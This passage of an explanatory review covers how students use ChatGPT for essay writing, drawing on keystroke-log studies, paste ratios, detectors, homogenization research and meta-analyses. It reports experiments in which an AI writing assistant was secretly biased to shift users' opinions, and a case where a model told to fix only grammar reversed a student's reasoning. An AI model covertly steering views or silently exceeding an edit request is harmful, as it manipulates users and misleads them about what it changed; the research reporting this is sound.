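| Keystrokes and pastes | Which words she typed, pasted and deleted, and when | Whether the words she typed came from an AI reply |
| Successive versions | How the essay changed | Why it changed |
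| Screen video | What she had open while she wrote | What she was thinking, unless she talks |

In *Discovering how students use generative artificial intelligence tools for academic writing purposes*, researchers recorded the screens of 30 students who had 50 minutes to research and plan an essay, and encouraged them to narrate as they worked. Twenty-one of the students used generative AI. Narration can explain a long pause, but talking while planning may also change how a student plans.

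*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses two ratios to measure reliance on AI from these records. The human contribution ratio is the share of words in the final essay that the student typed instead of pasting from ChatGPT. The human edit ratio also counts deleted words. It adds the words the student typed to the words they deleted, then divides that sum by the sum plus the words they pasted.

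Suppose the ninth-grader types 300 words about the mascot, and ChatGPT produces 320:

| What she does | Contribution ratio | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her 300 words and pastes nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps her 300 words and adds ChatGPT's 320 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Deletes her 300 words and pastes ChatGPT's 320 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Types nothing and pastes ChatGPT's 320 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The edit ratio distinguishes the last two cases, which a teacher could not do by reading the final essays. But it also rises from 0.48 to 0.65 when the student deletes her own writing, because deletions count as work. A student with a high edit ratio was active, but little of her own work may be left in the essay.

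Christenson and colleagues used software to score how similar students' essays were to the chatbot's replies, and treated a higher score as a sign that the student had used more of the chatbot's wording. But if a student pastes in her own paragraph and asks for a grammar check, the reply will resemble her essay because it repeats her own wording.

Christenson and colleagues also went through each essay's revision history in Google Docs and marked when students were writing, editing, structuring or prompting. Text that was in the essay before the first prompt can't have come from the chatbot. It is harder to establish the order of a student's thinking, since she may plan for five minutes before typing.

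### What high school students took from ChatGPT

The high school students whom Beck and colleagues recorded asked ChatGPT for ideas and, when they reviewed their drafts, used it much as they would use Grammarly. Levine, who worked on the study, gave The Hechinger Report an example of a request for ideas: "What kind of mascots do other schools have?" A student who gets a list of mascots still has to decide whether her own school should change its mascot and why.

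Students were less impressed by ChatGPT's prose, which they called "too perfect" or "like a robot". One team asked it to edit their work, found that it had removed their jokes, and put the jokes back. That team's prompt log would contain only the editing request, so researchers need the later versions or the video to see that the students rejected some of the edits.

This is good evidence that students can be selective, at least when they work together in a classroom and know that researchers are watching. But a missing joke is easier to notice than a weak argument, so a student could rewrite every robotic sentence about the Miner and still accept the reasoning behind those sentences.

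Students can also get more than they asked for. *Prompting for scaffolding* analyzed schoolchildren's conversations with educational chatbots and found that requests for information were the most common, especially among younger students. But the chatbots often produced content for students who mainly wanted help doing the work themselves. A student whose request looks harmless in the log may therefore have received a finished paragraph.

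### One assignment, 77 students

The most detailed records of students writing an argument with AI come from a study by Jelson and colleagues of 77 American college students, recruited through university mailing lists and an online research platform. The assignment, adapted from a college entrance exam, asked students to spend about 30 minutes writing an essay on machines replacing human workers. They had to take a position and relate it to at least one of three supplied perspectives. They wrote in an editor that logged every keystroke and paste, and could choose to use a version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in another tab.

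The researchers published two analyses of these students. In the first, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, sorted the messages using Flower and Hayes's model of writing. They then grouped the students by what they mostly asked for:

| Main kind of request | Students |
|---|---|
| None | 6 (8%) |
| Planning, such as ideas, facts or a structure | 16 (21%) |
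| Putting the student's own idea into words | 5 (6%) |
| Reviewing existing text | 9 (12%) |
| Writing a whole essay or a large part of one | 25 (32%) |
| A mixture | 16 (21%) |

Twenty students at some point asked ChatGPT for a complete essay, often in their first message, while adding little or nothing of their own to the assignment. Very few wanted help putting an idea into words. Students who knew what they wanted to say seem to have been mostly willing to write it themselves, while many others wanted ChatGPT to decide what to say.

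The second analysis, *NIRVANA*, groups the same students by the two ratios:

| Group | Students | Average contribution ratio | Average edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 (48%) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Collaborators | 15 (19%) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Drafters | 11 (14%) | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Vibe Writers | 14 (18%) | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Just under half of the students, the Lead Authors, submitted essays made up largely of their own text. Jelson and colleagues write that most students did so, which they think may ease worries about dependence on AI, but strictly this describes only the Lead Authors. About a third of the students, the Drafters and Vibe Writers, submitted essays that were almost entirely ChatGPT's. Drafters typically wrote something themselves, then replaced it with ChatGPT's version. Vibe Writers had ChatGPT produce the essay and typed almost nothing into the editor.

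These shares probably depend heavily on the setting. Nobody graded the essays, the reward was a one-in-five chance of winning $10, and the advertisement said the study was about ChatGPT.

In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) found much lighter use in six sections of graded writing courses at Boston University. The instructors taught students to use ChatGPT critically and allowed them to generate up to half of a paper with it. Students asked it to write new text in only 18.6 percent of 290 prompts. In 50 papers, students marked 8.2 percent of the words as AI-generated, and about half the students marked none.

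The 8.2 percent is probably an underestimate, because students didn't have to mark their own text if ChatGPT had revised it, and revision was the most common request. The students had also chosen a course that encouraged AI use, and they volunteered their papers and logs. Even so, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a third of students in an ordinary class would hand in ChatGPT's essay.

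### Ownership without grades

Nobody graded the 77 students' essays, so neither analysis shows which way of using ChatGPT led to better ones. The researchers instead measured readability, using sentence length and word difficulty. Lead Authors wrote the easiest essays to read. Essays with more of ChatGPT's text used harder language, but that doesn't make their arguments better. Students who sent more messages also wrote longer essays and spent more time on them, but neither length nor time measures quality.

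The researchers asked students how much they felt the essay was theirs. Those who mainly used ChatGPT to write large parts of it felt less ownership than those who used it for planning, for reviewing or not at all. Students who used it for planning didn't differ significantly from those who never opened it, but only six students never opened it, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

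Jelson and colleagues find the planners' strong sense of ownership potentially concerning, with good reason. If the ninth-grader takes her thesis and reasons from ChatGPT but types every sentence herself, she may sincerely feel the essay is hers, even though she skipped most of the planning.

Students with less confidence in their writing sent more messages, mainly to get help with wording and reviewing. They weren't more likely to ask for ideas or whole essays. The researchers suggest that motivation and time pressure matter more for those requests.

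*When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14,863 logged exchanges between Korean eighth-graders and a chatbot that helped them write in English. Among 15 students studied more closely, the weaker ones tended to ask the chatbot to write sentences for them, while the stronger ones asked for vocabulary. The weaker students found the chatbot's step-by-step hints discouraging. Because the task was mostly about English, the study offers little evidence about which students rely on AI to make their arguments.

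### Two students who asked for the same thing

Two of the 77 students show how much the choice of record matters. The dataset calls them P77 and P57.

P77 pasted most of the assignment into ChatGPT and got a complete essay. In later messages, P77 gave a brief opinion, that progress is generally good but people should beware of relying too much on machines, and asked ChatGPT to add it to the essay and contrast it with the other perspectives. P77 then pasted the new version into the editor and submitted it unchanged, so a graph of the essay's length over time shows a single jump at the end.

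P57 also began by asking ChatGPT for a complete essay, after rewording the assignment and choosing one of its three perspectives. P57 kept ChatGPT's essay as a reference, pasted none of it, and wrote a different one.

| Record | P77 | P57 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Asks for a full essay | Asks for a full essay |
| Replies | A full essay | A full essay |
| Pastes from ChatGPT | The whole essay | None |
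| Final essay | ChatGPT's | Different from ChatGPT's |

A researcher who had only the prompts would conclude that both students delegated the essay. P77 might even look more involved, because P77 sent follow-up messages with an opinion. That conclusion would be wrong for P57, who did not request the essay in order to submit it. Researchers who sort students by their conversations alone, as Contractor and Reyes did at Middlebury, could make the same mistake.

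Measuring how much text students pasted avoids overstating ChatGPT's role but can understate it. Of the 77 participants, P57 and P30 are both Lead Authors by contribution ratio. P30 used ChatGPT mainly to check spelling, grammar and vocabulary. But P57 read a complete answer to the assignment before writing, and Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that many of P57's ideas may have come from it.

Someone could check which of the reasons, warrants and objections in ChatGPT's essay reappear in P57's. But a match would not prove that P57 took the idea from ChatGPT, because the assignment gave everyone the same three perspectives to start from. Two people who have read that machines are good at repetitive work may well make the same point about factories.

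### Copying and reworking

Students appropriate AI text both when they copy it and when they rework it into an argument of their own. The number of words they change is a poor indicator of which they have done. Suppose ChatGPT gives the ninth-grader the sentence "A mascot should unite students around a shared identity." If she changes it to "A school symbol ought to bring pupils together through common values", she has replaced most of the words but kept the reasoning. If she instead asks herself whether the Miner already unites students whose grandparents worked underground, and then adds "today's" before "students", she narrows her warrant with a single added word.

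Several of the 77 students fit neither category neatly:

| Student | Who supplied the final wording | Who supplied the argument |
|---|---|---|
| P26 | ChatGPT, with light edits | Mostly ChatGPT, including the position |
| P54 | ChatGPT, replacing the student's draft | The student, plus one idea from ChatGPT |
| P74 | 87% ChatGPT | Partly the student, through detailed instructions |

Two of the researchers, both writing instructors, replayed P26's session and saw a student adjusting the style of an essay that ChatGPT had largely written, although P26 is a Collaborator by the ratios. P54 wrote three paragraphs before sending ChatGPT any message, but still ended up with ChatGPT's version.

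A student, P74, gave ChatGPT a warrant in a prompt, writing that much labor doesn't need human intelligence "because the end product is well defined". P74 also rejected one conclusion as "a bit too whimsical". Counting pasted words would miss this reasoning, but P74 still got little practice in working it into prose.

At Boston University, Madsen Hardy and colleagues found that few of the AI passages in student papers were whole paragraphs, and they argue that students must therefore have selected, revised and woven in the rest. Using shorter passages does involve selection, but a student can paste a single sentence without revising it. Half of the AI passages offered discussion, analysis or synthesis, where writers usually explain what their evidence means, so a paper with only 8 percent AI text could have taken some of its most important reasoning from ChatGPT.

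*Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays* (Yang and Raković, 2024) offers some evidence that essay quality is related to how writers handle AI text. Yang and Raković analyzed 1,445 sessions in which writers could reject an AI suggestion, accept it unchanged, or accept and modify it. Writers who often accepted suggestions unchanged produced lower-quality essays. The study measured quality by features such as sophisticated vocabulary, complex sentences and cohesion, not by the strength of the argument. Yang and Raković describe the effects as causal, but the writers chose what to do with each suggestion.

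### Timing as a sign of over-reliance

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether a teacher could spot over-reliance on AI from timing alone, since typed text appears gradually and pasted text appears all at once. They used CoAuthor, a public collection of 1,447 sessions in which 63 crowdworkers (people paid online for short tasks) wrote stories and essays. The crowdworkers could request suggestions of up to about 20 words from GPT-3, an older language model.

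The average AI insertion was 68 characters long, compared with 36 for a burst of the writer's own typing. Writers deleted only 7 percent of the AI's characters, slightly less than the 10 percent they deleted of their own.

Writers may have kept 93 percent of the AI's text because they had already judged it good enough. They had asked for these short suggestions, could turn them down, and typically paused for almost three seconds after accepting one. The figure could also be a sign of over-reliance. Davalos and Zhang found that programmers left only 14 percent of the code suggestions they accepted unchanged. One possible reason is that bad code fails when someone runs it, while an essay with a bad warrant still reads smoothly. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including the length of the suggestions.

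CoAuthor contains no sessions in which someone pasted in a whole essay, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400. In each, a program pasted one to three blocks that made up at least 90 percent of the text, then lightly edited the result. A classifier that used only timing and the size of insertions and deletions identified nearly all the simulated sessions and misclassified one of the 1,447 real sessions as pasted. It was much worse at distinguishing ordinary AI use from writing with little or no AI.

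The near-perfect result is partly due to the simulation's design, as Davalos and Zhang acknowledge, because they defined the simulated behavior by its large pastes. They write that they simulated it because no public dataset captures people pasting in AI text wholesale and editing it lightly. But *NIRVANA* appears to contain some real cases among its 14 Vibe Writers. Running the classifier on those students would be a small but useful test.

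Schools would also need to handle a flag for pasting carefully. A simpler rule that flags any single insertion longer than 511 characters caught 97 percent of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the real ones. If these rates held in a school where 50 of 1,000 essays were pasted in, the rule would flag nearly all 50 and about 16 of the other 950, so about a quarter of the flagged essays would be flagged wrongly.

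The rate could easily be worse in practice, since students who draft on a phone or dictate their essays also produce sudden blocks of text. The rule would probably have flagged P54, who wrote a full draft first. It would not have flagged P57 or a student who slowly retyped ChatGPT's essay from another screen. Davalos and Zhang sensibly recommend using a flag only to start a conversation with the student.

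### Connecting the process to later writing

Even a perfect record of P77 and P57 would show only who did the work on one essay. P57 plausibly got more practice at arguing, but might have learned little from it. P77 might have read ChatGPT's essay closely before submitting it and remembered how it handled the opposing view. Jelson and colleagues didn't ask either student to write again without AI. Davalos and Zhang also had no data on learning, and VISAR's usage logs don't measure it either.

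Researchers can link logs to scores on a later unaided test, as Contractor and Reyes did for a small number of students who had mostly delegated their essays. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) does this for assignment problems instead of essays. It compares later exam scores across several patterns of AI use, including adopting the AI's answers with little thought and trying the problems first. Scores varied with how students had used the AI, and those who had access but never used it did about as well as the control group. Since students chose how to work, the ones who tried first may simply have been more diligent.

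An experiment could assign students to work like P77 or P57 instead of letting them choose. Every student would get the same AI essay about the mascot. Half could paste from it, and the other half would have to close it before writing. Researchers would use keystroke logs to check whether students complied, and every student would later write about the phone ban on their own.

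## What over-reliance looks like in the finished essay

Few teachers see keystroke logs, so most have to look for over-reliance in the finished essay and in what the student says about it. Several signs can suggest over-reliance, but all of them also appear in essays that students wrote without AI.

### Smooth paragraphs with a gap in the reasoning

Suppose the ninth-grader writes, "The mine closed in 1961. Consequently, the Miner no longer works as a mascot." "Consequently" signals that the second sentence follows from the first, but the student doesn't explain why. An essay can have many such connecting words but hardly any warrants.

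In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays from a public collection. About half the essays explained the advantages of car-free cities, and the rest argued about the American Electoral College. GPT-5 scored every version on scales from 1 to 5. The scale closest to warrants is argument depth, the number of reasoning steps between a claim and its evidence.

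| Average score | Student's essay | AI told to "improve" it | AI told to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 2.64 | 4.09 | 3.99 |
| Argument depth | 2.13 | 3.04 | 3.36 |
| Range of perspectives | 1.62 | 1.97 | 3.43 |

With the vague request, the essays became well connected, but their reasoning was only middling and they still gave little space to other points of view. The students' own essays scored even lower on depth, so a missing warrant is not by itself a sign of AI use. The sign is prose that is much better organized than the reasoning, but a fluent writer who was never taught to explain evidence will produce the same mismatch, and so will a student who wrote the essay alone and had a parent polish it.

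No student took part in the rewriting, so these are the scores a student would get by accepting every change. GPT-5 may also have been biased toward text from a closely related model.

A polished essay can hide weak cohesion in the student's original. Inoshita and colleagues divided the original essays into thirds by cohesion score. After the vague request, the weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 and the strongest from 3.49 to 4.12, narrowing the gap from 1.40 points to 0.05. A teacher could no longer spot struggling writers by their disconnected paragraphs.

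### Newer models hide more

Earlier language models left weak writers more to do themselves. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of Hong Kong secondary students learning English as a foreign language. In 2022, 44 students wrote with models such as GPT-2, which produced one or a few sentences at a time. After ChatGPT's release, another 46 wrote with much more capable chatbots. Two raters marked the work for content, language and organization, using the scheme from Hong Kong's school-leaving exam.

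About a fifth of students scored 10 or more out of 15 whether they used the newer or the older models, but far fewer of those with the newer models scored below 5. Lower-ranked students with the newer models often averaged nearly double the marks of students at the same rank with the older models. The gain was largest in content, followed by organization, and smallest in language.

Susanto and colleagues explain that weak writers struggled to join the isolated sentences older models produced, but could copy whole connected passages from newer ones. Over-reliance therefore used to show in the essay as poorly connected sentences. Texts written with the newer models were also about equally complex whether they earned high, middling or low marks, so sophisticated vocabulary and long sentences were a poor guide to quality.

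The comparison has serious weaknesses. Neither group wrote arguments. The first wrote stories and the second wrote feature articles, and this change of genre could account for part of the gain. Susanto and colleagues also ranked students by the marks they earned with AI. Without an unaided essay, they can't show that the weakest writers gained most, although that is a reasonable interpretation of the missing low scores. It is also unclear which models the second group used, because the paper lists Claude 3.5, which Anthropic released a year after the stated end of data collection.

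The masking was incomplete, since students with more AI text in their work tended to get lower marks. The AI text may have been worse, or weaker writers may have used more of it. Current models are much stronger than those from 2023, so the masking is probably more complete now.

### Essays that resemble each other

If many students take ideas from the same model, their essays may become more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) describes an early test of this with 38 experienced freelance writers, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings.

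Padmakumar and He had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much the wording of those points overlapped with points from other essays on the same topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was significant, although both models supplied about a third of the text. The increase came from the text the model inserted, since the parts people wrote themselves were no more alike than before. It was about 8 percent, too small to notice by comparing two essays.

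Later research suggests the effect depends on how people use AI. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 American adults write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without AI and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini. Of the 55, 28 had the chatbot write little or nothing, and the rest relied on it heavily. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from all the others. The light users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI.

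This kind of map can exaggerate clusters, and people chose how heavily to use the chatbot. But the pattern may help explain why Contractor and Reyes found no added similarity at Middlebury, where most AI users mainly asked for explanations.

Essays can also become more alike in some respects but not others. In the experiment by Inoshita and colleagues, AI rewriting reduced the variance in cohesion by 68 to 78 percent, but the range of perspectives varied as much as before or more. Variation in argument depth fell when the prompt was vague and rose when it asked for stronger arguments. The 34 essays with the most original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 in structural originality, though some drop would be expected because extreme scores tend to move toward the middle when measured again.

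AI feedback might make essays more alike even if students write every word. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models' comments on essays with comments from people. On one measure of meaning, the models' comments were 27 to 50 percent closer to one another than the human comments were. The models' comments also prompted students less often to consider what their ideas implied, evaluate their own writing or connect points across the essay. The comparison does not show whether students who receive such comments write more similar essays.

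Classmates' essays can look alike for many reasons other than AI. If a teacher assigns the same two articles about mascots, leads a discussion of them and tells everyone to put the rebuttal in the fourth paragraph, the students' fourth paragraphs will be much the same. Similarity across a class also can't show which students relied on AI.

### Positions that move toward the AI's

A student may also end up arguing for something she didn't believe when she began. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes another early experiment, in which 1,506 American adults each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggested text from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

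People whose AI assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose own views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

A follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing in schools and the death penalty, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*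 reports that suggestions that appeared while people wrote changed their views more than ready-made arguments did. Composing a sentence with an AI may therefore influence a student more than reading the same point in an article.

The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show what AI suggestions can do to opinions, not what an ordinary chatbot usually does. Abdulhai and colleagues studied heavy users of an ordinary chatbot, whose essays tended toward neutrality. The share of essays that stayed neutral on money and happiness was 69 percent higher than among people without AI. That increase is relative, so if 30 of 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of 100 heavy users' essays would be. But people with no firm opinion also have more reason to let a chatbot write, so the chatbot may not have changed anyone's mind.

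Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three AI models revise the same drafts. One student had concluded that America was not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason no longer supported. The model had also received an expert's comments on the draft, which may have encouraged it to change more than the grammar. Still, a student who accepted the revision without rereading it would hand in a fluent passage that contradicted itself.

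Writers can miss such changes because they feel in charge. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analyzed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the effort people would otherwise have spent finding ideas and words. They didn't notice the AI's influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

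A change of position can equally be a sign of learning. The ninth-grader changed her claim when she remembered the town museum, without using AI. A teacher who sees only the final essay can't tell that a student changed position, let alone why. If students wrote one sentence on what they think before opening a chatbot, the teacher could at least see the change, and the student could then explain it.

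### References that lead nowhere

Chatbots sometimes invent sources, and a teacher can check a reference in a minute or two. Students at Notre Dame and in the Saudi course caught some invented references themselves, so the ones that reach a teacher are probably ones nobody checked. It is hard to tell how common invented references are from the essay comparisons by Susanto, Inoshita and Abdulhai, because their teams scored language, structure and stance instead of references.

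A student can't have read a source that doesn't exist, but she may have built the whole argument herself and asked a chatbot for a citation at the last minute. She may also have mistyped an author's name or copied a faulty reference from someone else's bibliography, so a teacher who can't find a source should ask her about it before accusing her.

Accurate references don't prove independent work either. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 undergraduates at American universities who used AI for writing assignments. Some justified using AI text by saying they had checked its facts and cited the original sources. Checking sources is a useful skill, but a student can verify every source in an argument that a chatbot constructed.

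### Authors who feel little ownership

People who let AI write much of an essay often don't feel it is theirs. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did, but were about as satisfied with the result. In smaller experiments, Christenson and colleagues found that few students with unlimited AI access were willing to submit the essay as their own, and Kosmyna and colleagues found that ChatGPT users struggled to quote from the essays they had just written.

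In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 adults up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new message to the chatbot, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish alone and how much they trusted the AI to help. On average, confidence fell by 0.12 points with each exchange and trust rose by 0.11.

| Confidence during the session | People | What they did and felt |
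|---|---|---|
| Stayed about the same | 171 | Strongest ownership |
| Fell by at least two points | 83 | Asked for more direct edits and kept more AI text than the stable group; weakest ownership |
| Fell, then recovered | 33 | Asked for more comments on their writing than those whose confidence only fell; ownership in between |

The other 15 people's confidence rose, though for some only temporarily. The scale makes falls easier to detect than rises, because the main groups started at about 6 out of 7, where a two-point gain is impossible. Everyone also had AI, so part of the fall may reflect how hard people found the essay once they started. The direction of cause is also unclear. Watching a chatbot rewrite her paragraph could make a student doubt herself, or a student who already doubts herself could be more likely to ask for the rewrite.

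Some students feel they own text that a chatbot wrote. The 20 undergraduates gave Kim and colleagues 23 kinds of justification for using AI, most commonly that the assignment was just busywork. Others were about authorship. One student had written only the prompts but considered them the essential part, and another had trained ChatGPT to imitate her style. Fifteen of the 20 changed or contradicted their reasoning during the interview. Two approved of AI as long as they didn't copy and paste, but when the researchers compared their essays with their chat logs, they found that both students had pasted AI text without realizing it.

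Such mistakes may become more likely with time. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people who had developed ideas with AI were later less able than a control group to tell where the ideas came from. So a student could be sincere when she claims an AI's idea as her own. If she disowns her essay, the reason may just be that the topic, mascots, didn't interest her.

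### Why surveys can rank careful students last

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and sorted them into four types: Strategic (34 percent), Instrumental (31 percent), Dialogic (30 percent) and Dependent (4.5 percent). The Strategic students, who used AI most deliberately and critically, scored lowest on the survey's measures of writing outcomes.

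Hossain blames the wording of the questions on outcome scales, which typically ask students to agree with statements such as "I use generative AI tools to achieve X". A student who plans her own argument and uses AI only to test a claim she is unsure of will disagree with many of these statements. Her score will be low because AI contributed little, but a researcher could mistake this for poor writing.

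This criticism is persuasive and applies well beyond one survey. But the survey doesn't show that Strategic students wrote better than the others, because its outcomes were self-reported. The 4.5 percent figure for Dependent users also seems low, given that a third of the students in Jelson and colleagues' study submitted essays written almost entirely by ChatGPT. Those essays were ungraded, which may explain some of the difference, but students may also be reluctant to describe themselves as dependent, or unaware that they are.

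Asking students at what stage they use AI is more informative than asking how often, because two students who both report using it every week could be skipping entirely different parts of the work. Bodei and colleagues asked 107 students in the UK about this and found that most used AI at only a few stages. Some used it early, for ideas, sources and plans, while others used it late, for drafting and reviewing.

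### Why detectors can't measure learning

An AI detector estimates the probability that a language model produced a text. Even a perfect detector would only establish where the wording came from. It couldn't show whether the student learned anything, which depends on what she can do afterward.

At Middlebury, the detector flagged far more text from students who had ChatGPT do some of the work than from those who mostly asked it for explanations. Yet the two groups, both small, wrote about equally well without AI a week later. Anyone who used the share of flagged text to measure learning would have expected a large difference.

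A low detector score can mislead just as easily. P57 may have taken ideas from ChatGPT's essay but wrote a different one, so there was no pasted text for a detector to find. Some of the undergraduates Kim and colleagues interviewed paraphrased AI text and ran it through detectors before submitting it, so in their cases a low score meant they had disguised the text successfully.

Kim and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that AI detectors are unreliable, can make students anxious and may be unfair to some groups. A false flag is especially damaging if a teacher takes it as proof that a student has learned nothing.

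### Asking the writer

A teacher can tell from the finished essay whether the evidence is relevant, whether a warrant connects it to the claim, and whether the reply to an objection answers it. If a source doesn't exist or a reason contradicts the conclusion, she can infer that the student failed to check something. But she can't tell from the essay alone who worked out the reasoning or whether the student could do it again.

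An oral defence, in which the student answers questions about her essay, adds some of what is missing. The teacher might ask the ninth-grader why a mascot has to represent today's students, or what a mining family would say to her point about the museum. She needs backing to answer the first question and a new counterargument to answer the second, so she can't answer either by reciting the essay. It also protects an honest student who left out a warrant because it seemed obvious, since she can supply it when asked.

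In a short unaided rewrite, the student gets 15 minutes in class, without devices, to write one paragraph. If she rewrites her paragraph about the poll, she may only be remembering it, so the teacher learns more by giving her a new piece of evidence, such as a petition from alumni to keep the Miner, or a new topic, such as the phone ban.

Three students who hand in equally good essays might do quite differently on these tasks. The following are predictions from what each task demands, not experimental results:

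| How she produced the essay | Oral defence | Unaided paragraph on a new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the argument herself | Good, unless she is nervous | Probably good |
| Studied an AI essay closely, then submitted it | Good | Uncertain |
| Submitted an AI essay she barely read | Poor | Depends on how well she already wrote |

The second student is the reason to use both the defence and the paragraph. She has learned this argument well enough to defend it, but she may not be able to construct another. The third student could be a strong writer who ran out of time. If so, a teacher would learn from the defence that she didn't do the work and from the paragraph that she can.

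Both methods can mislead a teacher. A shy student, or one speaking a second language, may defend her own essay badly, while a confident one can prepare by asking a chatbot what the teacher is likely to ask. Questioning a class of 30 for five minutes each also takes two and a half hours. The paragraph takes less time, but 15 minutes of writing is a small sample, and a student may have had a bad morning or know nothing about phone bans. If a teacher collects a paragraph every few weeks, comparing a student's paragraphs with one another shows her progress better than comparing any of them with her polished essay.

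## What research reviews and large school datasets add

A teacher who collects unaided paragraphs can follow one class, while research reviews combine dozens or even thousands of comparisons, and exam records can cover tens of thousands of students over years. The size of these sources makes them persuasive, but most of their data are about subjects other than writing and uses of AI other than drafting.

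### Forty-nine positive studies out of 75

In January 2026, the Harvard economist David Deming could find only a few good studies of AI in education, and they left him pessimistic. By November he had read about 75, most of them randomized trials, and they made him more optimistic. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones.

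Despite these findings, Deming still thinks it is bad for students to let AI "think and write for you", but he thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for those who do their own thinking first. The 49 positive studies in his tally include AI used for learning and feedback as well as writing, so not all of them are evidence for AI drafting. The tally also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one.

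A review can include only released studies. Publication bias arises when researchers or journals release some results more readily than others, usually the statistically significant ones. With 50 students per group, the invented school had only about a 17 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations from AI. If many schools ran the same experiment and only those that detected the gain published it, the average published gain would be about 0.5 standard deviations, two and a half times the true gain.

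Deming checks for publication bias by looking at preregistered studies, in which researchers post their plan before collecting data. He could confirm that 14 of the 75 studies were preregistered. Nine of those were positive, three were mixed or null, and two were negative. The positive share is 64 percent, almost the same as the 65 percent for all 75, so he concludes that the bias is probably not a serious problem.

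Fourteen studies are too few to show that. Nine of the 14 had positive results, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 35 to 87 percent for the true share of positive results. Because the 14 are part of the 75, it is fairer to compare them with the other 61, of which 40 (66 percent) were positive. The positive share among preregistered studies could plausibly be almost 30 percentage points lower than among the rest, or more than 25 points higher.

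Preregistration also doesn't require researchers to report their results. Deming could read only the preregistered studies that led to a paper. A better check would start from the registries and count the planned studies with no reported results.

He suspects that any bias may be in the opposite direction, because negative studies get more media attention. But journalists choose among studies already released, so their choices mainly affect which results the public hears about.

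### What remains after correcting for publication bias

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues tested 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses for publication bias and found strong evidence that it was severe. Methods for correcting this bias rely on patterns such as small studies reporting larger gains than big ones. After correction, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.000 to 0.323, so the true average could be close to zero.

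The effects also varied widely. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study could range from a loss of 1.5 standard deviations to a gain of 1.9. If effects follow a bell curve across that range, about four in ten would be losses. The researchers looked for conditions under which AI reliably helped and didn't find any.

Their pool includes studies published before 2023, which can't have tested students drafting with ChatGPT. It also contains whatever studies the 67 meta-analyses accepted, and correcting for publication bias can't fix a badly designed study. Lawson and colleagues found poorly matched comparison groups in studies used by two ChatGPT meta-analyses. Springer Nature has since retracted one of them, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post by the education researcher Ben Williamson. By then, other papers had cited it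 hundreds of times. Before the retraction, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* had re-analyzed its data and found no evidence of an effect after correcting for publication bias.

Deming's collection of studies is probably better, because most of them are randomized trials, but Bartoš and colleagues have the better test for bias. Together they give good reason to distrust the large average gains in earlier meta-analyses, but they offer little evidence that AI never helps.

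### How few studies can test cause and effect

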